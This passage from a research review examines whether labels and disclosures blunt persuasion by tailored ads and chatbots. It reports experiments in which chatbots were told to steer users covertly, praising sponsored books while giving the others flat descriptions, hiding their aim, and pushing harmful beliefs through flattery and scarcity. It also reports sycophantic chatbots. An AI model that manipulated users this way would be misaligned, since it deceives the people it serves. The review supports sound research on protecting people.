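Tailoring can exploit a bias only if people differ in how strongly it affects them and the sender can tell who is more susceptible. Brown and colleagues' meta-analysis found wide differences in loss aversion. But the experiments above matched messages to party, age, openness or pulse, which may be poor guides to whether a countdown will work on someone. Marta's lender can judge this more directly by recording who said yes to the last countdown.

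The extra persuasion would also have to come from something other than better or more relevant reasons. Researchers could test this using the elaboration likelihood model. If tailoring makes a message more relevant, people should think about it harder, so tailoring should make strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less so. If tailoring works through a bias, it should strengthen an empty cue as much as a sound one. For example, researchers could show countdowns to people who had proved sensitive to them, make half the deadlines real and half false, and see whether the false ones worked as well.

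Showing that an empty cue swayed someone does not show harm, because the person might have wanted the thing anyway. Experimenters would need to record participants' goals and limits beforehand, such as the most they were willing to repay on a loan, and check whether tailored messages led them past those limits. Letting participants reconsider a day later would help distinguish a change of mind from a lapse.

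Finally, the tailored appeal would have to beat the strongest bias appeal sent to everyone. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) tested personality matching and bias appeals in separate studies, so it can't show whether the two work better together. In the first study, 400 people liked AI-written and human-written personality-matched advertisements about equally. In the second, 800 people compared advertisements that used general appeals such as authority, consensus and scarcity, and preferred the AI-written versions 59.1% of the time.

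The best hint in the recent work that messages exploit a weakness also involves no profile of the recipient. In the conversations Hackenburg and colleagues studied, inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had made things up (*r* = 0.05). If people were partly treating the number of arguments as evidence of their quality, a sender could exploit that in everyone without tailoring the message.

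## Experiments on labels that name the source, the sponsor or the targeting

A label adds a line of information beside a message without changing the message itself, which makes it the easiest defence to add. It may state that the sender matched an advertisement to the reader's personality, that an AI model wrote the text, or that a company paid for the recommendation. In most experiments on such labels, people noticed and believed the label but chose much as they would have without it.

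### Pop-ups on matched advertisements

Carrella and colleagues tested a direct warning, of the kind a browser extension could give if it compared each advertisement with the user's personality and flagged suspiciously good matches. For their three main studies, they recruited people who scored in the top or bottom 30% on openness to experience, and showed each person 15 political advertisements that had run on Facebook in Britain, with the pictures removed. Ten advertisements matched the person's openness and five did not. A pop-up covered five of the matching ones, picked at random, until the person closed it. The final version of the pop-up read "This advertisement appears to be written in a style tailored to appeal to you", and named psychological microtargeting as the likely cause.

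Everyone rated all three kinds of advertisement, so the researchers could compare ratings from the same person, which makes small effects much easier to detect. A pilot that compared two separate groups, 565 people in all, had a 25% chance of detecting the effect the researchers were looking for, while each main study had at least a 94% chance. The table gives the results in points on a five-point scale of rated persuasiveness.

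| Study | People | Advantage of matched over unmatched advertisements | Reduction when the pop-up appeared | 95% confidence interval for the reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 666 | 0.215 | 0.026 | −0.044 to 0.097 |
| 2a | 432 | 0.149 | 0.033 | −0.039 to 0.106 |
| 2b | 669 | 0.171 | 0.063 | 0.001 to 0.126 |

Carrella and colleagues concluded that the pop-up had no meaningful effect, which is a little stronger than their data allow. They took a 5% fall in ratings as the smallest effect of interest, which is about 0.14 points, or between 63% and 92% of what matching had added. They also counted any effect below 0.126 points as practically zero, so a pop-up that removed four-fifths of the advantage from matching in Study 2a would have counted as ineffective. The studies do show that the advantage remained. Going by the averages, the pop-up removed 12%, 22% and 37% of it.

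In Studies 2a and 2b, the instructions explained microtargeting to all participants before the first advertisement. The comparison therefore measures only what a pop-up adds to this general warning, and would miss any caution the warning itself produced.

Like Simchon and colleagues, Carrella and colleagues measured rated persuasiveness, which is a weak guide to behaviour. Participants rated statements such as "Overall, I like this ad" and "I would click on this link after seeing the ad". The ratings have some value, since Carrella and colleagues cite research in which people who found anti-vaping advertisements more persuasive were later less inclined to vape. They also suggest that some participants took the warning as confirmation that the advertisement suited them, which would have kept ratings up even if the warning made people more careful.

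### Explanations of why you are seeing an advertisement

Carrella and colleagues suspected that their participants didn't mind the targeting much because they knew it drew on their own answers to earlier surveys. Kim, Barasz and John (2019) had tested how much the origin of the data matters in *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?* According to The Intercept, 449 paid participants browsed a website with an advertisement, and only the explanation of why they were seeing it varied. People who read that the ad was based on their activity on other websites were about 24% less interested in buying or in visiting the advertiser than people who saw no explanation or who read that it was based on their browsing of the same site. In a related experiment, interest was 17% lower when the explanation mentioned "information that we inferred about you" than when it mentioned information people had supplied themselves.

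These figures measure stated interest in relative terms, but Carrella and colleagues' pop-up did not produce this kind of reduction. Kim and colleagues attribute it to a broken norm about how personal information should flow. People expect a shop that asks for their email address to send them offers, but they don't expect it to track their phone from aisle to aisle.

When the use of data seems acceptable, explaining it can make an advertisement work better. Kim and colleagues also ran two field studies within loyalty programmes that customers trusted. According to Boston University's *Can online ad transparency enhance ad effectiveness?*, customers clicked on recommended items more often when the company revealed an acceptable use of their data. *Transparent Behavioural Targeting Boosts Ad Effectiveness by 17%* describes an Ohio State University study by Christopher Summers and colleagues.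 In that study, a caption telling people that an advertisement was targeted at them because of their online activity raised their intention to buy by 17%. The caption helped only when the advertisement really was targeted and people thought it fitted them.

An ad explanation can describe the same data as "your online activity" or "other websites." The first, vaguer phrase may flatter the reader by suggesting that the product is for someone like her, while the second makes her think about being tracked. A company that writes its own explanations has good reason to prefer the vaguer phrase. The Intercept noted that Facebook's explanation at the time was very general and sat behind a small button that was hard to find.

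A reader who rejects an advertisement because of how the sender got her data punishes the sender, but she has not necessarily judged the offer any better. If Marta learned that the lender had tracked her late-night visits to a comparison site, she might close the page in disgust, and she would be just as likely to do so if the loan were cheap.

### Labels that name an AI model as the author

An identity label tells people only who or what produced a message. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument about one of four policies on which few people have firm views, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers had corrected factual errors in the arguments by hand. One group was told that the text came from "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", another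 that a human policy expert had written it, and the rest saw no author label.

The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.74 points on a 0–100 scale. With the AI label, the shift was 0.11 points larger than with no label (confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). Even at the low end of that interval, the label would have reduced the effect by only about 18%. The label did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Of those who saw the label, 94.6% believed that an AI model was the author, so few people had overlooked or doubted it.

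Of five characteristics the researchers examined, only age mattered. Older participants moved about three points less when they thought the author was an AI model than when they thought it was a human expert (interval −5.80 to −0.46). The result was barely significant after correction for multiple tests, so it needs repeating. The label "expert AI model" also limits the study because it endorses the source as well as disclosing it, and the two effects may have cancelled out.

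*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reduces that worry, because one group in its experiment saw a plain notice that the chatbot was an AI, together with the EU's label for AI-generated content. A conversation with the chatbot raised support for a policy by 13.1 points in that group and by 12.6 points in the group without the label. The researchers could rule out a label effect of more than 3.7 points, and 97.8% of participants remembered the label.

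Labels of this kind have a clearer effect on what people think of the source. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a study by Karinshak and colleagues in which people rated AI-written vaccination messages above those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention when they didn't know who had written them. Once they knew, they preferred the agency's messages and trusted the AI's less. In an American survey experiment by Zoizner et al. (2025), people rated news attributed to AI as negatively as news from outlets on the other political side, and were as unwilling to read it. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes studies by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset this.

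Gallegos and colleagues point out that people's ratings of a political message are a poor guide to how much it persuades them. Zoizner and colleagues' result raises the possibility that a label works mainly by making people skip the message, which experiments cannot detect if they require everyone to read it.

### Whether people lower their guard with an AI

Several researchers have suspected that an AI label might make a message more persuasive. Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025), in *Receptive to AI*, gave participants a message that argued against their view and varied only its supposed author. In one study, 457 people read a message about universal healthcare. Those who thought ChatGPT had written it saw it as less biased, more informative and less intended to persuade than those who thought another participant had. The gap in perceived persuasive intent was much larger when the supposed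 human author was an expert on the topic (5.26 for ChatGPT, 6.54 for the expert).

In two further studies, people said they were more open to a vaccination message from an AI model than from a social media influencer, and more open to a gun control message from an AI model than from an advocacy group. Influencers and advocacy groups are weak comparisons because they have an obvious interest in persuading people. Lu and colleagues mostly measured how receptive people felt, and describe their evidence on changed attitudes as preliminary. Tormala warned in Stanford's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* (2025) that the findings hold whether or not the information is accurate.

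The result on perceived intent complicates the case for relying on identity labels. A chatbot follows its operator's instructions, which may be to sell something. A label that leads people to think a machine isn't trying to persuade them makes them less aware of the message's purpose, even though they know more about its source.

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes a second way an AI label could lower resistance, based on experiments by Tomaino and Jung. Every participant discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better, with a language model instructed to change their mind, but some believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI contradicted it less, used "but" and "however" less often, gave fewer reasons for their own position, and were more persuaded. When asked why, people described an AI's position as fixed or hard-coded,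 so they saw no point in trying to change it.

Wood and Quinn's review suggests that arguing back is also how people resist after a forewarning. The AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that the AI could change its mind, and when they gave participants the goal of persuading it. Tomaino reports that the advantage also disappeared when participants received a message they could not answer. A notice that encouraged people to argue with a chatbot might therefore protect them better than one that only identified it as one.

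In the live debates described in the previous section, Salvi and colleagues found that people who thought their opponent was an AI had 37.4% higher odds of moving towards its position. This is only a correlation, and people may have guessed that they were talking to an AI because its arguments were good.

Two experiments that used chatbots to argue people out of poorly supported beliefs found no such advantage. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had 955 people describe a belief they held and debate it with GPT-4o, introduced as either an AI or an "expert". Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points on a 0–100 scale, and the label made no significant difference. Unlike Tomaino's participants, they did not use the connecting words of argument less with the AI. Of those who met the "expert", 21% suspected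 an AI, but leaving them out did not change the result.

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, found that a chatbot reduced belief in a Covid conspiracy theory more when it was labelled as human. The final sample was 554 people with negative views of the Covid vaccine. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points among those who debated it with a chatbot labelled as AI, and by about 13 among those who thought they were talking to a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker. The same model wrote the replies under both labels, with the same instructions. People saw the supposed human as more neutral and less of a threat to their freedom. The researchers found no clear difference in how much the groups reported arguing back.

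Part of that gap may arise because Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, and who may have been more suspicious in general. No one in the AI group could be excluded on equivalent grounds. The excluded people resembled the rest in age, education and initial belief, but those comparisons would not reveal a difference in gullibility.

| Experiment | Topic | AI label compared with | Effect of the AI label |
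| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Little-discussed policies | No label | None detected (+0.11 points) |
| *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* | Policy | No label | None detected (+0.06 points) |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Little-discussed policies | Human policy expert | None detected (−1.04 points) |
| Boissin and colleagues | Conspiracy theories and other weakly supported beliefs | "Expert" | None detected |
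| Ballot and colleagues | Covid conspiracy theories | Supposed human | About 6 points less persuasion |
| Tomaino | Everyday opinions | Supposed human | More persuasion |

Comparing AI-labelled text with unlabelled text estimates how a labelling rule would affect text that now appears without an author, and the estimated effects are consistently close to zero. Comparing it with text labelled as human-written estimates what a sender gains by posing as a person, as the undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView did, and those results conflict. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people may be more wary of AI on health matters that concern them personally, and that opinion of chatbots may have soured since Boissin and colleagues collected their data. Either could also explain why Tomaino's participants, who were discussing exercise, showed so little wariness.

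Labelling an AI as politically biased has a clearer effect. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which 2,144 Americans discussed an economic question with ChatGPT, which tried to move them towards the consensus among economists. Some first read that its training data leaned towards the party they opposed, and some of these also saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party. Perceived bias made the chatbot less persuasive. Such a warning gives people a reason to expect slanted arguments, while a bare "AI-generated" label does not, and some people take that label as a sign of neutrality.

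### "Sponsored" labels on a chatbot's recommendations

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined how people respond to sponsor labels, which shoppers see far more often than AI labels. In January and February 2026, 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. Software randomly marked a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others used a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

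Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or steering and, if so, which books the system had favoured. They could also exchange the book for $1. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let participants choose again between the book and the money. The detection score in the table is the share of the books a participant named that were sponsored, averaged across participants, with zero for anyone who noticed nothing.

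| Shopping condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after the reveal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
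| Chatbot instructed to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Position on the page hardly mattered, but in the chat, the instruction to persuade raised the rate by 34 percentage points over placement alone. The labels and the warning reduced that increase by 5.7 points, about a sixth, which was not statistically significant. Judging by the standard errors, the true reduction could be anywhere from nothing to 12 points. The labelled and unlabelled persuasion groups also took part about two weeks apart, so the comparison is slightly less secure than one within a single experiment.

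The transcripts suggest why the label did so little. The chatbots steered people as much by what they wrote about the other books as by praising the sponsored ones. They attached caveats to unsponsored titles far more often than to sponsored ones, and often gave them short, flat descriptions. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. Conversations with more of this unequal treatment were more likely to end with a sponsored choice, but the models chose their tactics in response to each shopper, so the link may not be causal. A "Sponsored" tag draws attention to the book that carries it but doesn't tell the shopper that a lukewarm description of another book is part of the same sales effort.

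Some models also used the label to favor the sponsor, presenting sponsorship as a sign of quality. The labels did not otherwise change what the chatbots wrote.

Plainly visible "Sponsored" labels raised detection, but only to 35.1%. Salvi and colleagues think people noticed the label but did not treat it as evidence about the chatbot's advice. The question may also have lowered the figure, because shoppers might not call an openly marked promotion bias. In the group without labels, only 22.3% noticed any steering, and most of the others suspected nothing. Those who did notice were right about the favoured books 80.1% of the time.

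Learning the truth afterwards changed few decisions. In each group, 30% to 39% of people first kept their book. Among those whom a chatbot had tried to persuade, the share then fell by about five points, or roughly one keeper in seven. It fell just as much among those who had seen the labels from the start, so they evidently learned something from the full explanation that they had not learned from the labels. Salvi and colleagues take the similar rates of keeping the book across groups as a sign that the persuasion produced real conviction. That may be right, but the sponsored books were chosen at random and were no worse on average than the rest, so even people whom the chatbot had pushed into a choice had no particular reason to regret it. A real sponsor may pay to promote the product with the highest margin, and a loan or an insurance policy would be a harder test than a novel.

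Older research on sponsored articles, videos and posts gives a more favourable picture of labels, mainly because it measures different outcomes. Eisend and colleagues (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content*, found that disclosure makes people more likely to recognise advertising and think about the advertiser's motives. It also makes them see the brand less favourably and the source as less credible. Labels also helped the book shoppers spot promotion, but they kept choosing the promoted books.

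### Advisers and designers who admit their influence

A financial adviser who earns a commission resembles a sponsored chatbot, except that the adviser can react when the client learns of the commission. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked people to estimate the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. An adviser who could examine the jar more closely suggested a figure to each of them. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate. Others earned more when it was high, and the researchers told only some of the estimators about this incentive.

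Advisers with no reason to mislead suggested about $16 on average, those with a hidden incentive about $20, and those with a disclosed incentive about $24. Estimators discounted the advice when they knew about the incentive, but not nearly enough. Their estimates averaged about $14 with honest advisers, $17 with a hidden conflict and $18 with a disclosed one, and disclosure made them less accurate. Cain and colleagues proposed that advisers exaggerated partly to make up for the discount they expected, and partly because they felt free to exaggerate once they had disclosed the incentive.

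Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, found that people trusted advice less when the adviser disclosed a personal interest, yet felt more pressure to follow it. Turning down the advice after such an admission can look like accusing the adviser of dishonesty or refusing them a favour. The pressure eased when a third party made the disclosure, and when people could decide in private or change their minds later. The effect probably matters less for advertisements and chatbots than for brokers and doctors, because someone choosing a loan alone on her phone has more privacy than a client across a desk.

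*Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, 2015) tested whether defaults still work when people are told about them. Participants filled in a hypothetical version of the form on which people state what medical care they would want if they became too ill to say. One kind of care was already selected. Some participants learned about the default before they filled in the form, and others learned afterwards and could revise their answers. The default still influenced both groups. The researchers welcomed this because it means that a nudge need not be secret to work, so a hospital or pension fund could announce its defaults without losing their benefit. Marta's lender could likewise admit that it had ticked the insurance box for her and still sell the insurance. People might be more careful with a form that had real consequences.

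### Why opinions of the sender move more than choices

Labels that name an AI author, a sponsor or an adviser's commission mainly change what people think of the sender. Readers trust the source less, or in some cases more, and their choices shift a little, not at all, or, in Cain and colleagues' experiment, in the wrong direction. Only labels that revealed tracking across websites or a political slant in the chatbot clearly reduced response, and the evidence for the tracking label is limited to what people said they would do.

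The most likely explanation is that some labels require more judgment than others. Someone who dislikes being tracked can refuse the offer for that reason alone, without estimating how much the advertisement has influenced her. Someone who learns that an adviser earns a commission, or that a chatbot is promoting certain books, still has to decide how much of the advice to discard. The coin-jar estimates show that people do this badly even when they know which way the advice is biased. People who know that an anchor has influenced them likewise don't know how much to correct for it.

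A "Sponsored" tag on Marta's loan offer would confirm what she already assumes, but a line stating that she would repay £3,276, including insurance, on a £2,000 loan would let her compare the offer with other loans, whatever she thought of the lender.

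## Experiments on disclosing persuasive intent and tactics

Besides naming an author or sponsor, a notice can tell people what the sender wants them to believe or which tactics a message uses. Three experiments from 2026 tested such notices on people talking to persuasive chatbots. The notices reduced the chatbots' influence by about half in two experiments and by 78% in the third. These results are the best evidence so far that awareness can protect people.

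### Quoting the chatbot's instructions

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, by Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr, reports an experiment with three groups, two of which the previous section described. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults held a conversation of two to six rounds with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. All first read that the chat was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. One group then saw a plain chat window. The second had to spend at least ten seconds on a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge, and a banner repeated the message throughout the chat.

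The third group saw the same card with an intent disclosure added. A highlighted box read "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion" and gave the position the chatbot would argue for. The box also revealed that the chatbot had been told not to mention this goal. Below the box, the card quoted the instructions and listed the chatbot's methods, such as presenting facts, data and expert opinions. The chatbot had no information about which group a person was in.

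Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 0–100 scale with no notice, by 13.1 points with the AI label and by 6.3 points with the intent disclosure. After adjustment for people's starting opinions, the increase was 6.8 points smaller with the disclosure than with the label (interval 4.4 to 9.3). The estimated effect was in the same direction for all 60 policies.

A study that finds no significant difference between a label and no label may have been too small to detect one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore ran an equivalence test. Before collecting data, they decided to treat any effect smaller than 3.7 points as negligible. They then rejected the possibilities that the label lowered or raised persuasion by 3.7 points or more. The 90% confidence interval for the label's effect ran from −1.97 to 2.08.

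People who saw the intent disclosure argued back more. On a seven-point scale of how much they looked for flaws and objected in their heads, they scored 0.49 points higher than people who saw only the label. In the chat, 15.5% of them typed an explicit disagreement, such as "not convinced", compared with 7.1% of people who saw no notice. They were not significantly angrier, which suggests that they resisted more by counterarguing than through reactance.

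They also rated the campaign's methods as less acceptable (by 0.34 points out of seven) and supported penalties more strongly, such as holding organisations that use this approach publicly accountable (by 0.35). The AI label had no such effect.

### A general warning, and tags on each reply

Orchinik and Rand (2026) used a much shorter notice about language models in general in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. It warned that the models can present information selectively and have motives beyond accuracy, and it included the sentence "They can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate." In the first of two experiments, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The chatbot argued against each person's starting opinion, or in a random direction if that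 opinion was near the middle of the scale.

Across both experiments, warnings reduced the change in people's opinions by 48.1% (interval 36.8% to 59.5%). The general warning reduced it by 1.8 points in the first experiment and 3.2 points in the second.

Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the chatbot would take. This more specific warning reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect by 3.5 points. It was not detectably better than the general warning (*p* = 0.86), but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit. Trust in generative AI fell by 0.83 points on a 100-point scale, which could be due to chance (interval −2.35 to 0.69).

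*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested notices about persuasive tactics. In the study, 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice on a topic such as work or personal data. The chatbot had hidden instructions to steer them towards a harmful belief, for example that overworking leads to better outcomes, using tactics such as flattery, scarcity and appeals to authority.

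About half of the participants used an interface called DISARM. After the third reply, a notice in the middle of the screen warned them that the chatbot could be manipulative and named the kind of pressure in its latest message. From then on, a small tag appeared under every reply that used a tactic, marking the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking a reply highlighted the relevant phrase, named the tactic, explained how it might affect the reader and identified the hidden incentive it might serve. People could also open a running summary, laid out like a nutrition label.

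Beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal on a 0–100 scale without the interface and 3.3 points with it, or 78% less. After adjustment for topic, the difference was 12.1 points (interval 7.9 to 16.3).

The design may exaggerate the tags' benefit. The chatbot was instructed to back off when a person resisted, so anyone whom the tags made more resistant probably faced gentler persuasion. A lender would have no reason to give its chatbot that instruction.

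### Why these notices worked and others failed

Warnings about what a chatbot does have also failed to reduce its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real dispute in their lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. Some saw a banner above the chat that read "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." A stronger version added that this harms relationships and well-being.

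Both versions lowered trust in the chatbot and made it seem less objective. But people remained about as convinced that they had been in the right, and were no more willing to apologise or make amends. The estimates do not rule out a small benefit, of up to about *d* = 0.20 on feeling in the right.

| Experiment | What the notice revealed | When people saw it | Reduction in influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
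| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Aim, position, methods and concealment | Before and during the chat | About 50% |
| Orchinik and Rand | That chatbots can have motives and be selective | Before the chat | 48% |
| Smith and colleagues | Tactics and hidden incentives | After the third reply and from then on | 78% |
| Salvi and colleagues | That the chatbot would promote some books, and which ones | Before and during the chat | About 17%, not significant |
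| Ibrahim and colleagues | That the chatbot may flatter | During the chat | None detected |

Timing explains little of this pattern. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's label and intent disclosure appeared at the same moments on the same card and banner, but only the disclosure worked. The flattery warning stayed on screen throughout the conversation and still failed. DISARM's first notice came only after three replies, yet its effect was the largest. However, none of these experiments varied the timing of a single notice, and *AI Watchdog* (2026), a study of alerts against manipulative chatbots, treats the best moment for a warning as an open question.

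A better explanation is whether the label told people anything new. In all three of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's groups, 98% to 99% of people said they had talked to an AI, so the label told them what they already knew. Nearly 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. The chatbot's identity does seem to matter when people would otherwise get it wrong. Ballot and colleagues' participants changed their beliefs almost twice as much when they thought the chatbot was a person.

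People who got no disclosure, though, already tended to agree that the chatbot had been trying to persuade them (about 4.6 on a seven-point scale), and the disclosure raised this by less than a point. But they couldn't have known that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its aim. The card revealed everything at once, so the experiment can't show which part made the difference.

The same idea may explain why naming the chatbot's side had no detectable further effect in Orchinik and Rand's experiment. Anyone can see which side a chatbot is on after a reply or two. In DISARM's 12-person pilot study, the tags helped little when the manipulation was obvious, and the researchers made the chatbot subtler for the main experiment.

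But people must also be able to use what they learn. Someone who learns that a chatbot is arguing for one side can look for objections and return to the opinion she had just given the researchers. Someone flattered by a chatbot would have to argue against herself. The book shoppers had no earlier choice to return to, and the labels they saw revealed little about how the chatbot was steering them. This explanation comes from comparing experiments with different topics, models and measures, so it needs a direct test.

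As in the older forewarning experiments, participants may also have guessed that the researchers hoped they would resist. Two results suggest this is not the whole explanation. Orchinik and Rand's specific warning gave the plainest hint but worked no better than the general one, and the people who read that a chatbot might flatter them could have guessed just as easily.

Other results fit this explanation well. DISARM gave repeated hints and had the largest effect, while the book experiment, in which people chose something they expected to receive, found only a small one. In all three successful experiments, people reported their opinions immediately after the chat. Orchinik and Rand's first experiment also asked people which of two charities should receive $100, but averaged the answer with four survey questions. A better test would ask for the same opinions weeks later, in a survey that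 didn't mention chatbots. Until someone runs one, the true reductions could be well below those in the table.

### Why part of the effect remains

A well-informed person should not always ignore a persuader. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had AI models check the 12,681 factual claims in their study's conversations, and the models rated 95.7% of them accurate. Boissin and colleagues concluded from an experiment that chatbots change minds by producing compelling messages, regardless of who people think wrote them. If that is right, people who learn a chatbot's aim still have some reason to change their minds.

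Suppose a reader thinks a policy is equally likely to be good or bad (all figures here are invented). A neutral adviser recommends 80% of good policies and 20% of bad ones, so a recommendation should raise her confidence that this one is good from 50% to 80%. A paid advocate would recommend it either way, so the recommendation alone should not change her confidence. But if an advocate can find strong evidence for 80% of good policies and only 50% of bad ones, strong evidence should still raise her confidence to about 62% (0.8/1.3). If she learns that the adviser is an advocate, her confidence should therefore rise by about 12 points instead of 30.

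The same reasoning suggests why a general warning could be so effective. A person in the middle of a chat can rarely check the studies and statistics that the chatbot cites, so she has to rely on its word, and its purpose matters a great deal. This reasoning may also explain why DISARM removed more than the others, since a case that depends on flattery and appeals to authority is less persuasive once people see the tactics.

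Incomplete recall accounts for a smaller share of the remaining persuasive effect. Of the people who saw the intent disclosure, 79.1% remembered it correctly. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimated its effect on people who took it in by dividing the average reduction by the difference in recall between the groups (6.66/0.777), which gives 8.57 points. Perfect recall would therefore remove about two more points and still leave more than four. This probably overstates the role of memory, because the calculation assumes that the disclosure had no effect on people who later failed to remember it.

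People also seem to correct only partly for an influence they know about, as Wilson and colleagues' four conditions would predict. DISARM users showed no resistance in 40.5% of their messages, a figure that includes messages sent before the first notice appeared. They disputed the substance of the advice in 28.4% and challenged the chatbot's motives in only 4.6%. Users who went along with the chatbot more often also moved further towards its goal (*r* = 0.28), though they may have been easier to persuade from the start.

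Careful reasoning doesn't fully protect people who don't know how strong the influence is. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulated perfectly rational users talking to a flattering chatbot. Users who suspected flattery but were unsure how much to expect formed badly false beliefs much less often than unsuspecting users, but some still did. None of the three successful notices included a figure for how far such a conversation usually moves opinions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's card could have included the chatbot's average effect, about 13 points.

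Finally, some of the remaining effect may not be persuasion. DISARM's participants discussed statements they had rated low, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people answer again, whatever happens in between. This drift could account for part of the remaining 3.3 points. Orchinik and Rand's chatbots usually argued against people's starting opinions, so the same drift would also count as persuasion in their experiments. Their warnings may therefore have removed more than 48% of the real influence.

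### Honest advice, repeated warnings and dishonest senders

A warning that makes people resist persuasion can also make them reject good advice. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a chatbot had instructions to stay truthful while correcting economic misconceptions. Warning people that it was biased against their party reduced its persuasive effect by 28% (interval 16% to 40%). Among people who strongly held a misconception, 34.4% abandoned it without the warning and 22.1% with it. People who read the warning wrote more and argued more, as people did after the intent disclosure.

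That warning misled people about a truthful chatbot, but even an accurate notice could do similar harm. Suppose one chatbot is instructed to sell Marta a loan tonight and another to persuade her to call a free debt adviser. An honest disclosure of intent would make her more suspicious of both. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure halved the effect of a chatbot whose claims were mostly accurate, and none of the three successful experiments tested whether notices make people better at telling good advice from bad. Orchinik and Rand found that trust in AI barely changed, which is reassuring about the technology in general but doesn't answer that question.

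It is also unclear whether the protection would last. People saw these notices in a single session and had to read them or at least click past them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that the effect of their disclosure may weaken as people get used to it. In the DISARM pilot, people found a permanent panel of warnings overwhelming and rarely used it, so the researchers replaced it with the summary. The researchers also worry that an interface that keeps flagging manipulation might reassure people that it is safe to continue the conversation when it would be better to leave.

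An organisation that admits its aim loses about half of its persuasive effect and some of its reputation, while one that lies or says nothing loses neither. Senders would therefore have good reason to misreport their aims or describe them in reassuring words. In the study of economic misconceptions, a note that mentioned bias in general terms and said that AI companies try to correct it weakened persuasion significantly less than the notes that named a side. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

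DISARM cannot yet spot manipulation by itself, so it depends on the sender's honesty. Its tags came from the chatbot's plan, which recorded a tactic and an incentive before each reply, and no manipulative company would share that plan. Smith and colleagues first tried to identify tactics from the text alone. Two of them labelled the same 100 replies and agreed only moderately (0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A language model doing the same job agreed with them hardly more often than chance (0.01 to 0.11).

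## Surveys of how well people judge their own resistance

If people could tell when a message had influenced them, they would have less need for notices about a chatbot's aims. Many surveys ask people whether advertising, propaganda or manipulative websites work on them. The answers are good evidence of what people believe about their own resistance, and those beliefs matter because someone who feels immune has little reason to defend herself. To check whether the beliefs are true, a researcher needs separate evidence of what influenced whom.

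### Naming the causes of one's own choices

Nisbett and Wilson found that evidence in several experiments besides the one with the stockings. In one, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which the researchers had chosen to bring particular answers to mind. Students who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share who gave the expected answer rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but almost none gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

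When the researchers asked directly whether the word pairs could have had an effect, about a third of the students said yes. But these answers had little to do with the actual effects. Nobody reported an influence for some words, while for others the number of students who reported one was up to 2.4 times the number the cue had probably affected.

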